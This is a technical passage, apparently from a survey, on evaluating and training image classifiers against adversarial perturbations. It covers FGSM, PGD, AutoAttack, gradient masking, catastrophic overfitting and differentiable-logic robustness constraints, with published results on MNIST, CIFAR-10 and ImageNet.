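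A random start helps, but a single long step can still overshoot. In the one-feature example with ε = 1 and α = 0.2, if the random step goes down to −0.2, the FGSM step of 0.8 lands on 0.6, where the margin is −0.1, and the attack succeeds. If the random step goes up to 0.2, the attack ends at 1 and fails as before.

The attack succeeded more often than plain FGSM on two large ImageNet networks trained on adversarial examples. Wiyatno and colleagues regard this as a sign of masking, since a partly random direction should not beat the real gradient. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the random step made the attack stronger on every network, including those without adversarial training, so the size of the gain matters.

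Transfer attacks run FGSM or PGD on a substitute network, so they don't use the target's gradients. The substitute should be as similar to the target as possible and preferably share its training data. The attacker then selects images that the substitute mislabels with high confidence and tries them on the target. If the target's gradients are useful, a transfer attack should do worse than a direct one. It did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which kept 67.0% accuracy against FGSM images made on an independently trained copy, compared with 56.1% under direct FGSM. The choice of substitute makes a big difference, since FGSM images from a copy without adversarial training left the network with 85.6% accuracy, almost the same as on clean images.

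In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by contrast, training ImageNet networks on single-step attacks greatly increased their resistance to direct single-step attacks, but adversarial images made using other networks caused more errors than the direct attacks did. Training had made the networks' own gradients less informative.

### AutoAttack

PGD also has settings that a researcher can choose badly. A fixed step size may be too large or too small, and cross-entropy can produce vanishing gradients. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices by running four attacks with the same settings on every network:

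- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. Its loss divides the lead of the true label over the target by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 changes nothing.
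- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within ε.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, never its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

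Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Testing with a single attack could greatly overestimate a network's robustness. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted version.

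Weak tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, the first defence's accuracy was 26.9% and Mądry and colleagues' was 44.0%.

AutoAttack became the standard attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, but it isn't the strongest attack possible. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that temporarily exceeds ε during the search and then returns to the permitted region. The attack found more errors than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench networks, with about a sixteenth of the backward passes. Speed matters because AutoAttack took 115 and 177 hours on a single graphics processor to test the two leading CIFAR-10 networks.

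### Warning signs

A reader can often spot a weak evaluation from the published numbers. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD can search more of the same region, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
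- An attack with no limit on ε fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points.
- A larger ε doesn't increase the success rate.

One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests clearly shows the second sign. Its clean accuracy was 79.3%. FAB, which uses gradients, caused no errors, but Square Attack, which doesn't use them, cut the network's accuracy to 20.4%. With FGSM, overshooting can produce the fifth sign even when the gradient at the image is accurate, as in the one-feature example.

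Carlini and colleagues add checks on the attack itself. If doubling the number of PGD steps finds more errors, the original attack stopped too early. They also recommend trying at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one transfer attack, and not relying on the attack used in training. Bastani and colleagues' results support the last point. After they trained LeNet further on L-BFGS examples, L-BFGS found adversarial examples for 0.99% of images, a quarter fewer than the original 1.32%. Their own search still found them for 6.97%, barely below the original 7.15%.

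Passing every check doesn't prove that gradients are sound. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the five signs as a conclusive test, because some defences mask gradients without showing them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more active check, in which the researcher builds a two-class problem from the defended network so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak, and its failure on the original problem is little evidence of robustness.

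Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation incomplete without adaptive attacks. The researcher works out why standard attacks might fail on a particular defence, then designs an attack for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this process for thirteen defences, starting from each paper and its source code. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and different teams may design different ones, so their results lack the easy comparability that makes FGSM attractive.

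### What a formal verifier adds

A formal verifier tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label. In the one-feature example with a budget of 0.1, the margin falls steadily from δ = −0.1 to δ = 0.1, where it reaches its minimum of 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.025. Since the minimum is positive, no permitted change can cause an error. FGSM would also test δ = 0.1 and get 0.025, but ruling out errors at the other points requires knowing that the margin falls steadily across the range.

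Bastani and colleagues show how to set up such a problem for a ReLU network. Each ReLU has two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive, and the network is linear once every ReLU's case is fixed. An adversarial example exists if some combination of cases has a solution that lies within ε of the original image and has the wrong label. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Bastani and colleagues therefore searched only the combination that holds at the original image, which took about 1.5 seconds per MNIST digit. With this shortcut, the method is only an attack, because it can miss adversarial examples in the combinations it skips.

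Verifying the whole region can take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks in principle, but noted in 2019 that even modestly sized networks were often too hard to verify unless their designers had planned for it. They also note that a proof covers only the images checked. And a verifier can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, because it runs out of time or uses an approximation that is too loose.

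An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy and a verifier gives a lower bound, so they work best together. For an MNIST network trained with verification in mind, Croce and Hein report a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 93.96%, both at an ε of 0.3. This leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The gap is much larger for some networks trained on logical formulas.

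### How the tests rank

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, whether it used one gradient or a thousand. The tests differ in how strongly a high score indicates robustness, and the table lists them from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Test | Work per image | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient | The network is right at the one point that the first gradient picks out |
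| Random-start FGSM | 1 gradient | The same, for a gradient taken a little way from the image |
| PGD with restarts | Tens to thousands of gradients | Repeated gradient steps found no error, which means little if the gradients are masked |
| AutoAttack | About 1,000 gradients for the two Auto-PGD attacks, plus FAB and Square Attack | Four different searches found no error |
| AutoAttack and an adaptive attack | The above, plus expert time | A specialist who studied the defence found no error either |
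| Formal verification | From seconds to impractically long | No error exists within ε of the images checked |

Transfer attacks are weaker than PGD when the target's gradients are reliable but can be stronger when they aren't, so they are most useful as a check on the other attacks.

Recent work does not treat FGSM alone as a sufficient test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack and considers it much more effective than FGSM, especially on networks trained to be robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says FGSM takes little compute but tends to underestimate worst-case vulnerability. FGSM is still useful as a first test, since failing it is enough to show that a network is vulnerable at that ε. It also helps check PGD, because if a network's accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD, something is wrong with the PGD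 attack or with the gradients.

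## What does training on FGSM examples achieve?

Training on FGSM examples makes a network resist FGSM, but on its own it often does little or nothing against PGD. With a random starting point and some protection against sudden collapse, it comes within a few points of training on PGD examples and takes less computation. An engineer who can add a constraint could train on attacked images instead, so a constraint is worth using only if it does at least as well.

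### The min-max objective

Adversarial training aims for a low loss even at the worst point within ε of each training image. In symbols, the task is to

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small even for the worst permitted change, no permitted attack works on that image. But finding the exact worst change for a deep network at every training step is impractical, so each method uses an attack to approximate it.

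For a linear classifier with two classes, where FGSM is exact, Goodfellow and colleagues show that training on FGSM examples minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

where s is the score before the attack and ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the earlier example with four features, the classifier would train as if every score were 1.25 lower than it is. Any fall in this loss is a fall in the true worst-case loss. In a deep network, the loss on FGSM examples can also fall because the network has changed in a way that makes FGSM a worse attack.

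### What one training step costs

Training goes through the data in small batches. One step of FGSM training works as follows:

1. Run FGSM on each image in the batch, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights slightly against that gradient.

FGSM training takes two gradient computations per batch, one to create the adversarial examples and one to update the weights. Ordinary training takes only the second. PGD training creates its examples in N small attack steps, each with its own gradient, so it takes N + 1 computations. With seven steps it takes eight, four times as many as FGSM training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports a similar ratio in measured time, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

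The second stage treats the altered images as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues accept that neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but the loss on attacked images fell consistently in their experiments. The theorem gives less support to FGSM training, because a single step can land far from the maximum.

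### Early results: resistance to one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with equal weight on the clean images and their FGSM copies, at an ε of 0.25. Error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with two kinds of random noise of the same size still had FGSM error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. When the adversarially trained network did mislabel an FGSM image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It also misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images made on the undefended network, slightly more than under the direct attack. A transferred attack that succeeds more often than a direct one is a warning sign of masked gradients, though here the difference was small.

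Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet, using Inception v3, a large image classifier. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked copies and drew a new ε for each copy, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the results were too good:

| Test images | Accuracy of the FGSM-trained network |
|---|---|
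| Clean | 76.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 86.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 88.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% |

The network was 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and it changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to read the label from the change. They therefore recommend testing with one-step attacks that use the network's own prediction or a wrong target label instead of the true one.

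Label leaking disappeared when training and testing used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels, and suggests a different cause. For some values of ε, a network trained on one-step attacks had gradients on clean images that were slightly negatively correlated with its gradients on attacked images. A step that should raise the loss can then lower it. If this explanation is right, the attack may be pushing images the wrong way, and the network isn't necessarily using a hidden label.

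The ImageNet network had little protection against stronger attacks. After training on the least-likely-class attack, it had 74.5% accuracy under that attack at an ε of 8/255. Its accuracy was only 3.0% under an iterated version of the same attack, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under iterated FGSM, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 26.4%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss on one-step examples in two different ways. It can become robust everywhere within ε, or it can mask its gradients by curving its loss sharply near each image. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on Kurakin and colleagues' trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than before, so the problem was their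 direction.

Adding a random first step to the attack confirmed this. At ε = 16/256, it raised the ordinary network's error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, but it raised the adversarially trained network's from 26.6% to 64.8%. Training on this randomised attack didn't solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained that way was over 90% accurate under the randomised attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

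As a remedy, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposes taking some of the training examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. For one ImageNet network, this cut the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%. It didn't help against white-box attacks that were iterated or had a random start, so it is mainly a defence against attackers without access to the network.

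### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation and got robustness that held up under stronger tests. On CIFAR-10, at an ε of 8/255, their wide network trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The PGD-trained network described earlier had 56.1% and 45.8%, so testing with FGSM alone would have favoured the less robust network.

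Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn to classify clean images well when trained only on those. A network that must correctly classify every point within ε of each image needs a more complicated decision boundary than one that must correctly classify only the images themselves.

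PGD training worked far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but MNIST may be an unusually easy case. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that rounding every pixel to black or white produces similarly robust networks without adversarial training. Rounding removes a change of 0.3 to a pixel that started at 0 or 1. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a training method will work on photographs.

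### Random-start FGSM training

FGSM training had a poor reputation by 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter reported that a small change made it work. They start each attack by changing every pixel by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They then take one gradient-sign step of 1.25ε and clip the total change to between −ε and ε. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts, at an ε of 8/255.

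| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues conclude that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training, though their table supports a slightly weaker claim. Their best FGSM network matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Compared with PGD training using the same network and speed-ups, it trains almost six times faster but scores 4.6 points lower. On ImageNet, they used four graphics processors to train a network in 12 hours that kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD at an ε of 2/255.

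A good PGD score might only reflect masked gradients, so Wong and colleagues used a formal verifier, which doesn't depend on gradients. They trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and ran the verifier on both. At an ε of 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one, so this robustness is real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues could not verify networks for larger datasets in a reasonable time.

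Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to span the whole permitted region. Plain FGSM moves each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network is never trained on the changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the idea that this variety is crucial. It argues that the random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

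With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbation is about 89% of plain FGSM's. For a pixel whose gradient sign is positive, the random start puts the change anywhere between −ε and ε, and the step adds 1.25ε. If the start was above −0.25ε, clipping leaves the change at exactly ε. Otherwise, the change ends up between 0.25ε and ε. With a step of 2ε, every pixel ends at the limit wherever it started, so the length is the same as plain FGSM's. That setting had 0.0% accuracy in the table, which fits both explanations because a step of 2ε also removes the diversity.

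If a random start works because it shortens the changes, it should stop working once ε is large enough, since 89% of a long step is still long. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found such a limit. At an ε of 16/255, random-start FGSM training gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 30.7% for PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks with 0.0% accuracy under PGD had some robustness earlier in training. Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often works for a while and then fails suddenly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to zero even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse saves some of the robustness. When stopped early, the version without a random start kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

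The cause seems to be curvature. In the earlier one-feature example, the margin curved, so FGSM stepped over the errors and landed at δ = 1, where the margin was 0.7. In a second network with the straight margin m(δ) = 0.8 − 0.1δ, FGSM also moves to δ = 1, and the margin there is also 0.7. FGSM training therefore assigns both networks the same loss, even though the second is right for every permitted δ and the curved one still has errors that PGD training would find and correct. The curved network also has a higher margin after the attack than before it, which is the pattern of label leaking.

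Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, measured this curvature in real networks. They took the gradient at the image and at its FGSM copy, and calculated the length of the difference:

R = ‖gradient at x + ε × sign(g) − gradient at x‖₂

If the loss were linear between the two points, R would be zero and FGSM and PGD would choose the same direction. When they trained ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, R suddenly surged during training and accuracy under PGD fell at the same time. In PGD training, R stayed small. The networks ended up as follows, at an ε of 8/255 and with 20 PGD steps:

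| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| FGSM with a curvature penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training gave the network some resistance to PGD, since its 9.1% accuracy under that attack is better than zero. But a network trained on PGD examples reached almost five times that accuracy under PGD, even though its accuracy under FGSM was 40 percentage points lower.

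The surge in curvature coincides with the collapse, but that doesn't show what triggers the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse more closely by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two saved copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the collapse, the training attack and PGD pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 (1 would mean identical). Afterwards the cosine was 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed toward the errors that PGD found.

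Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust state to a collapsed one. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. On this account, the network drifts into the collapsed state without a lower training loss drawing it there, and the training loss doesn't steer it back.

Other recent explanations focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the image. Here, the FGSM change would be the pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that several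 classes share. Both explanations are compatible with the curvature account, which describes the shape of the loss that results from what the network has learned.

### Repairs

Some repairs change the attack used in training. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that use stronger random noise than Wong and colleagues did and leave out the clipping, and others that adapt the step size during training. Some methods choose a separate step size for each image, so that FGSM takes a shorter step where its approximation is poor.

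Other methods add a penalty to the loss. Huang and colleagues add a multiple of R, which penalises curvature of the loss along the FGSM direction. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* introduced gradient alignment, which penalises differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point. This penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, whereas R grows when either the direction or the length changes.

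*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises a more specific symptom of catastrophic overfitting. Before the overfitting sets in, a few training images start to have a lower loss after the attack than before it. Penalising these abnormal examples eliminated catastrophic overfitting in the paper's experiments, with negligible extra computation.

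Huang and colleagues' penalty appears to beat PGD training, with 45.8% accuracy under PGD compared with 44.4%, in about half the training time. But the comparison may favor the penalty, because their PGD-trained network was probably not as good as it could have been. Wong and colleagues got 50.7% from PGD training on a similar network, under an attack with more steps and more starts. The penalty also acts on the gradients that PGD relies on, so it is important to check for gradient masking. Huang and colleagues ran transfer attacks, which fooled the network trained with the penalty less often than direct PGD did, as expected if its gradients are useful to an attacker.

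Pan's repair keeps a running average of the weights during training. This average changes slowly, and it stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. When accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than a threshold, the program resets the weights to the average. The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combines it with penalties on the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images. With these penalties, training collapsed in half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it.

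The choice of attack also affects whether a collapse is detected. In Pan's experiments, a weak three-step PGD attack measured robust accuracy at 86% after the network had collapsed, while a ten-step attack revealed the collapse. An engineer who monitored training with the weaker attack would have thought robustness was improving.

Several of these repairs are constraints in the sense used here, because they penalise the curvature of the loss or changes in the outputs. The better FGSM-trained networks are therefore trained partly under constraints, so neither the attack nor the penalty accounts for the whole result.

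### The standard for other defences

Pan reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs, and describes it as the best known result for fast methods, which train against a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network reached 44.0% under the same attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, Pan's method reached 27.15%, 0.25 percentage points above the multi-step training used for comparison, with roughly half the computation. These results are very recent and come from one author. Larger networks usually do better, so the results are not an upper limit for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues raised accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 47.9% by replacing ResNet-18 with the deeper ResNet-50.

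A reasonable target for a constraint-trained network of similar size on CIFAR-10 is therefore about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ε of 8/255. An FGSM score is harder to interpret. The networks above that resisted PGD scored between 50% and 56% under FGSM, while the accuracy of those that scored above 90% under FGSM had collapsed under PGD. If a constraint-trained network scores far above 56% under FGSM on this test, masked gradients are a more likely explanation than exceptional robustness, unless stronger attacks confirm the result.

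### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on clean images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with PGD training. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell from 90.9% to 74.6%. Training on larger perturbations reduces clean accuracy further. In Wong and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it was 60.9% for a network trained at an ε of 2/255 and 55.5% at 4/255.

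In some early experiments, FGSM training caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced the error rate on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, so it improves clean accuracy when a network would otherwise memorise a small dataset and reduces it when the network already struggles to fit a large one. Although their network lost little clean accuracy, it also had almost no resistance to iterative attacks.

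High clean accuracy can be a sign of failure. In Wong and colleagues' table, the most accurate network on clean images has 0.0% accuracy under PGD, and in Pan's experiments clean accuracy rose during the collapse. Once the training attack no longer causes errors, the network is in effect training on clean images again. So when a paper reports that a defence provides robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack need to be measured on the same trained network.

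## How is a logical constraint turned into something a network can be trained on?

A logical constraint lets an engineer ask for more than the right label on attacked images, for example that the outputs barely move when the image does. The difficulty is that a formula is either true or false. If a small change to the weights leaves it false, gradient descent can't tell whether the change helped. A differentiable logic therefore translates the formula into a constraint loss that grows with the violation, and training minimises

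total loss = α × label loss + β × constraint loss

The label loss is normally the cross-entropy on the clean image, and the engineer chooses the weights α and β. Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2.

### DL2's translation rules

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) defines the translation that Casadio and colleagues also use. Its formulas compare terms, which can be almost any quantity with a usable gradient, such as a score, a probability, a sum of probabilities or a distance.

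| Formula | Constraint loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

Here ξ is a positive constant. Other comparisons reduce to these. For example, a = b means "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which gives a loss of |a − b|, and a < b means "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". The ξ term applies only when a and b are equal and provides no gradient, so the examples below omit it. Because "not" has no rule of its own, the translation moves it inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", and "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)".

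Under these rules the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula holds. Adding the losses suits "and", because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero. Multiplying them suits "or", because the product is zero if at least one of them is zero. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two rules in an overview table. This is presumably a misprint, since a product for "and" would give zero loss to a network that met only one of two conditions. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also uses the sum for "and" and the product for "or".

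Fischer and colleagues use "or" in a constraint for CIFAR-100, which has separate classes for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The constraint requires the total probability of these classes, P, to be either very small or very large, so that the network gives a confident answer about whether the photograph shows a person. Suppose "very small" means below 0.05, "very large" means above 0.95, and P is 0.3. The losses for the two options are 0.25 and 0.65, and the loss for the "or" is their product, about 0.16. At P = 0.3 the product increases with P, so gradient descent lowers P towards 0.05, the nearer threshold. If P started at 0.7, gradient descent would raise it towards 0.95.

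The size of the loss is less meaningful than whether it is zero, because writing the same condition twice, joined by "and", doubles the loss without changing what the formula means.

### Four conditions that all count as robustness

Casadio and colleagues compare four ways of stating that a network is robust around an image x. Each is a claim about every input x′ within ε of x. In the table, f stands for the network's outputs, and η, δ and L are numbers the engineer sets.

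| Condition | What must hold for every x′ within ε of x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true label has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The true label's probability is above η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ |

Standard robustness is a single comparison, shift ≤ δ, where the shift is the distance an attack moves the outputs. Its DL2 loss is max(shift − δ, 0). Casadio and colleagues set δ to 10, so a shift of 14 gives a loss of 4 and a shift of 6 gives zero. Strong classification robustness requires the true-class probability to be at least η, so its loss is max(η − probability, 0). They set η to 0.52, so a probability of 0.40 gives a loss of 0.12 and a probability of 0.60 gives zero.

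These two examples show why β is hard to set. At β = 0.2, the first violation adds 0.8 to the total loss and the second adds 0.024, because the first is measured in scores and the second in probabilities. The same β can make one constraint dominate training and leave another with almost no effect. Flinkow and Capucci avoid a fixed weight by rescaling the constraint loss during training to keep the size of its gradient in proportion to that of the label loss.

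### Which condition implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the outputs move by at most L times the change in the input, and the input changes by at most ε, then the outputs move by at most εL. The reverse doesn't hold, because standard robustness sets the same limit δ on the output shift for every input change up to ε. A shift of 5 from an input change of 0.01 is acceptable under a δ of 10, but a Lipschitz condition with L = 10 allows a shift of only 0.1.

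Casadio and colleagues trained with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the Lipschitz condition allowed the outputs to move by at most 1, while the standard condition allowed 10. The Lipschitz condition was therefore at least ten times stricter. If a network that learned it does better on a test of standard robustness, the result may be due to the stricter limit as well as the form of the condition.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because the other labels then share less than half of the probability and none can be more likely than the true one. The implication fails at a lower threshold. With η = 0.4, a network could give the true label a probability of 0.42 and a wrong label 0.45.

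The argument also requires the outputs to be probabilities, which they may not be in practice. Casadio and colleagues' networks output scores between −100 and 100, because the verifier Marabou could not handle softmax. A true-class score above 0.52 doesn't stop another label from scoring 30. Flinkow and Capucci also apply the threshold to raw scores, and note that this doesn't prevent the label from changing. On raw scores, neither condition implies the other, so the name "strong" is misleading. Fischer and colleagues state the condition for the logarithm of the probability but list a threshold of 0.52. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so they presumably mean log 0.52, or about −0.65.

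Neither the standard nor the Lipschitz condition implies either of the classification conditions. A network that gives every image the same scores satisfies the first two because its outputs never change, but it is no better than guessing. The reverse implication also fails, because the ambiguous digit described earlier can keep its label even when the outputs shift substantially.

This happens because the standard and Lipschitz conditions compare the network's output on nearby images with its output on the clean image, whether or not the clean output is correct. Casadio and colleagues prefer this because β then controls stability and α controls accuracy. If the constraint used the true label, it would also penalise a network that was stable around an image but misclassified it.

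Casadio and colleagues also warn that the classification conditions can contradict each other. If two training images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them lies within ε of both. The network would then have to give that point two different labels, which is impossible. They accept that this is rarely a problem in ordinary classification datasets, where images usually lie some distance from the boundary between classes.

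### Why classification robustness has no direct DL2 loss

The usual definition of classification robustness uses argmax, the function that returns the label with the highest score. Suppose the true label scores 2.0 and two wrong labels score 3.0 and 2.5. Argmax returns the label that scored 3.0, and it still does if training raises the true label's score to 2.1. The gradient of argmax is zero everywhere except at ties, where it doesn't exist. Casadio and colleagues conclude that DL2 can't express this condition, so they use strong classification robustness instead.

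The obstacle is the argmax, but the condition can be written without it. "The true label has the highest score" means that the true score is at least as high as each of the others, a series of comparisons joined by "and". In the example, the DL2 loss is (3.0 − 2.0) + (2.5 − 2.0) = 1.5, and it falls steadily as the true score rises. Fischer and colleagues used this rewriting in DL2's query language, which searches for inputs that satisfy a formula. Flinkow and Capucci later trained networks on these comparisons, using DL2 and other logics.

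### How training handles "for every input within ε"

A formula about every input near an image covers far too many points to check one by one. DL2 training replaces "for every" with a search for a counterexample:

1. Split the formula into the part that limits the input (within ε of the image, with valid pixel values) and the part that concerns the outputs.
2. For each image in the batch, run PGD inside the permitted region to minimise the loss of the negated output condition. If this loss reaches zero, PGD has found a violation.
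3. Compute the constraint loss of the original condition at the point that PGD found.
4. Add the label loss, and move the weights slightly against the gradient of the total.

The first step matters because a search that treated the ε limit as another penalty would have to reduce two terms of very different sizes. Fischer and colleagues note that gradient methods then tend to reduce one and neglect the other. PGD does not need this penalty because it returns to the permitted region after every step.

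The search takes a lot of computation. For their robustness condition, Fischer and colleagues ran 7 PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 419 seconds, compared with 41 for ordinary training.

This kind of training therefore contains an attack, just as adversarial training does. Flinkow and colleagues write its objective as

minimise the average of [ λ × label loss at x + (1 − λ) × max over x′ of constraint loss at x′ ]

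Constraint training keeps a separate loss term for the clean image, and its attack targets the constraint loss instead of the label loss. The attack doesn't need many steps. With one step of size ε, it would be FGSM applied to the constraint loss.

For strong classification robustness, even the losses are almost the same. If the threshold applies to the log-probability, the constraint loss is

max(log 0.52 − log p, 0) = max(cross-entropy − 0.65, 0)

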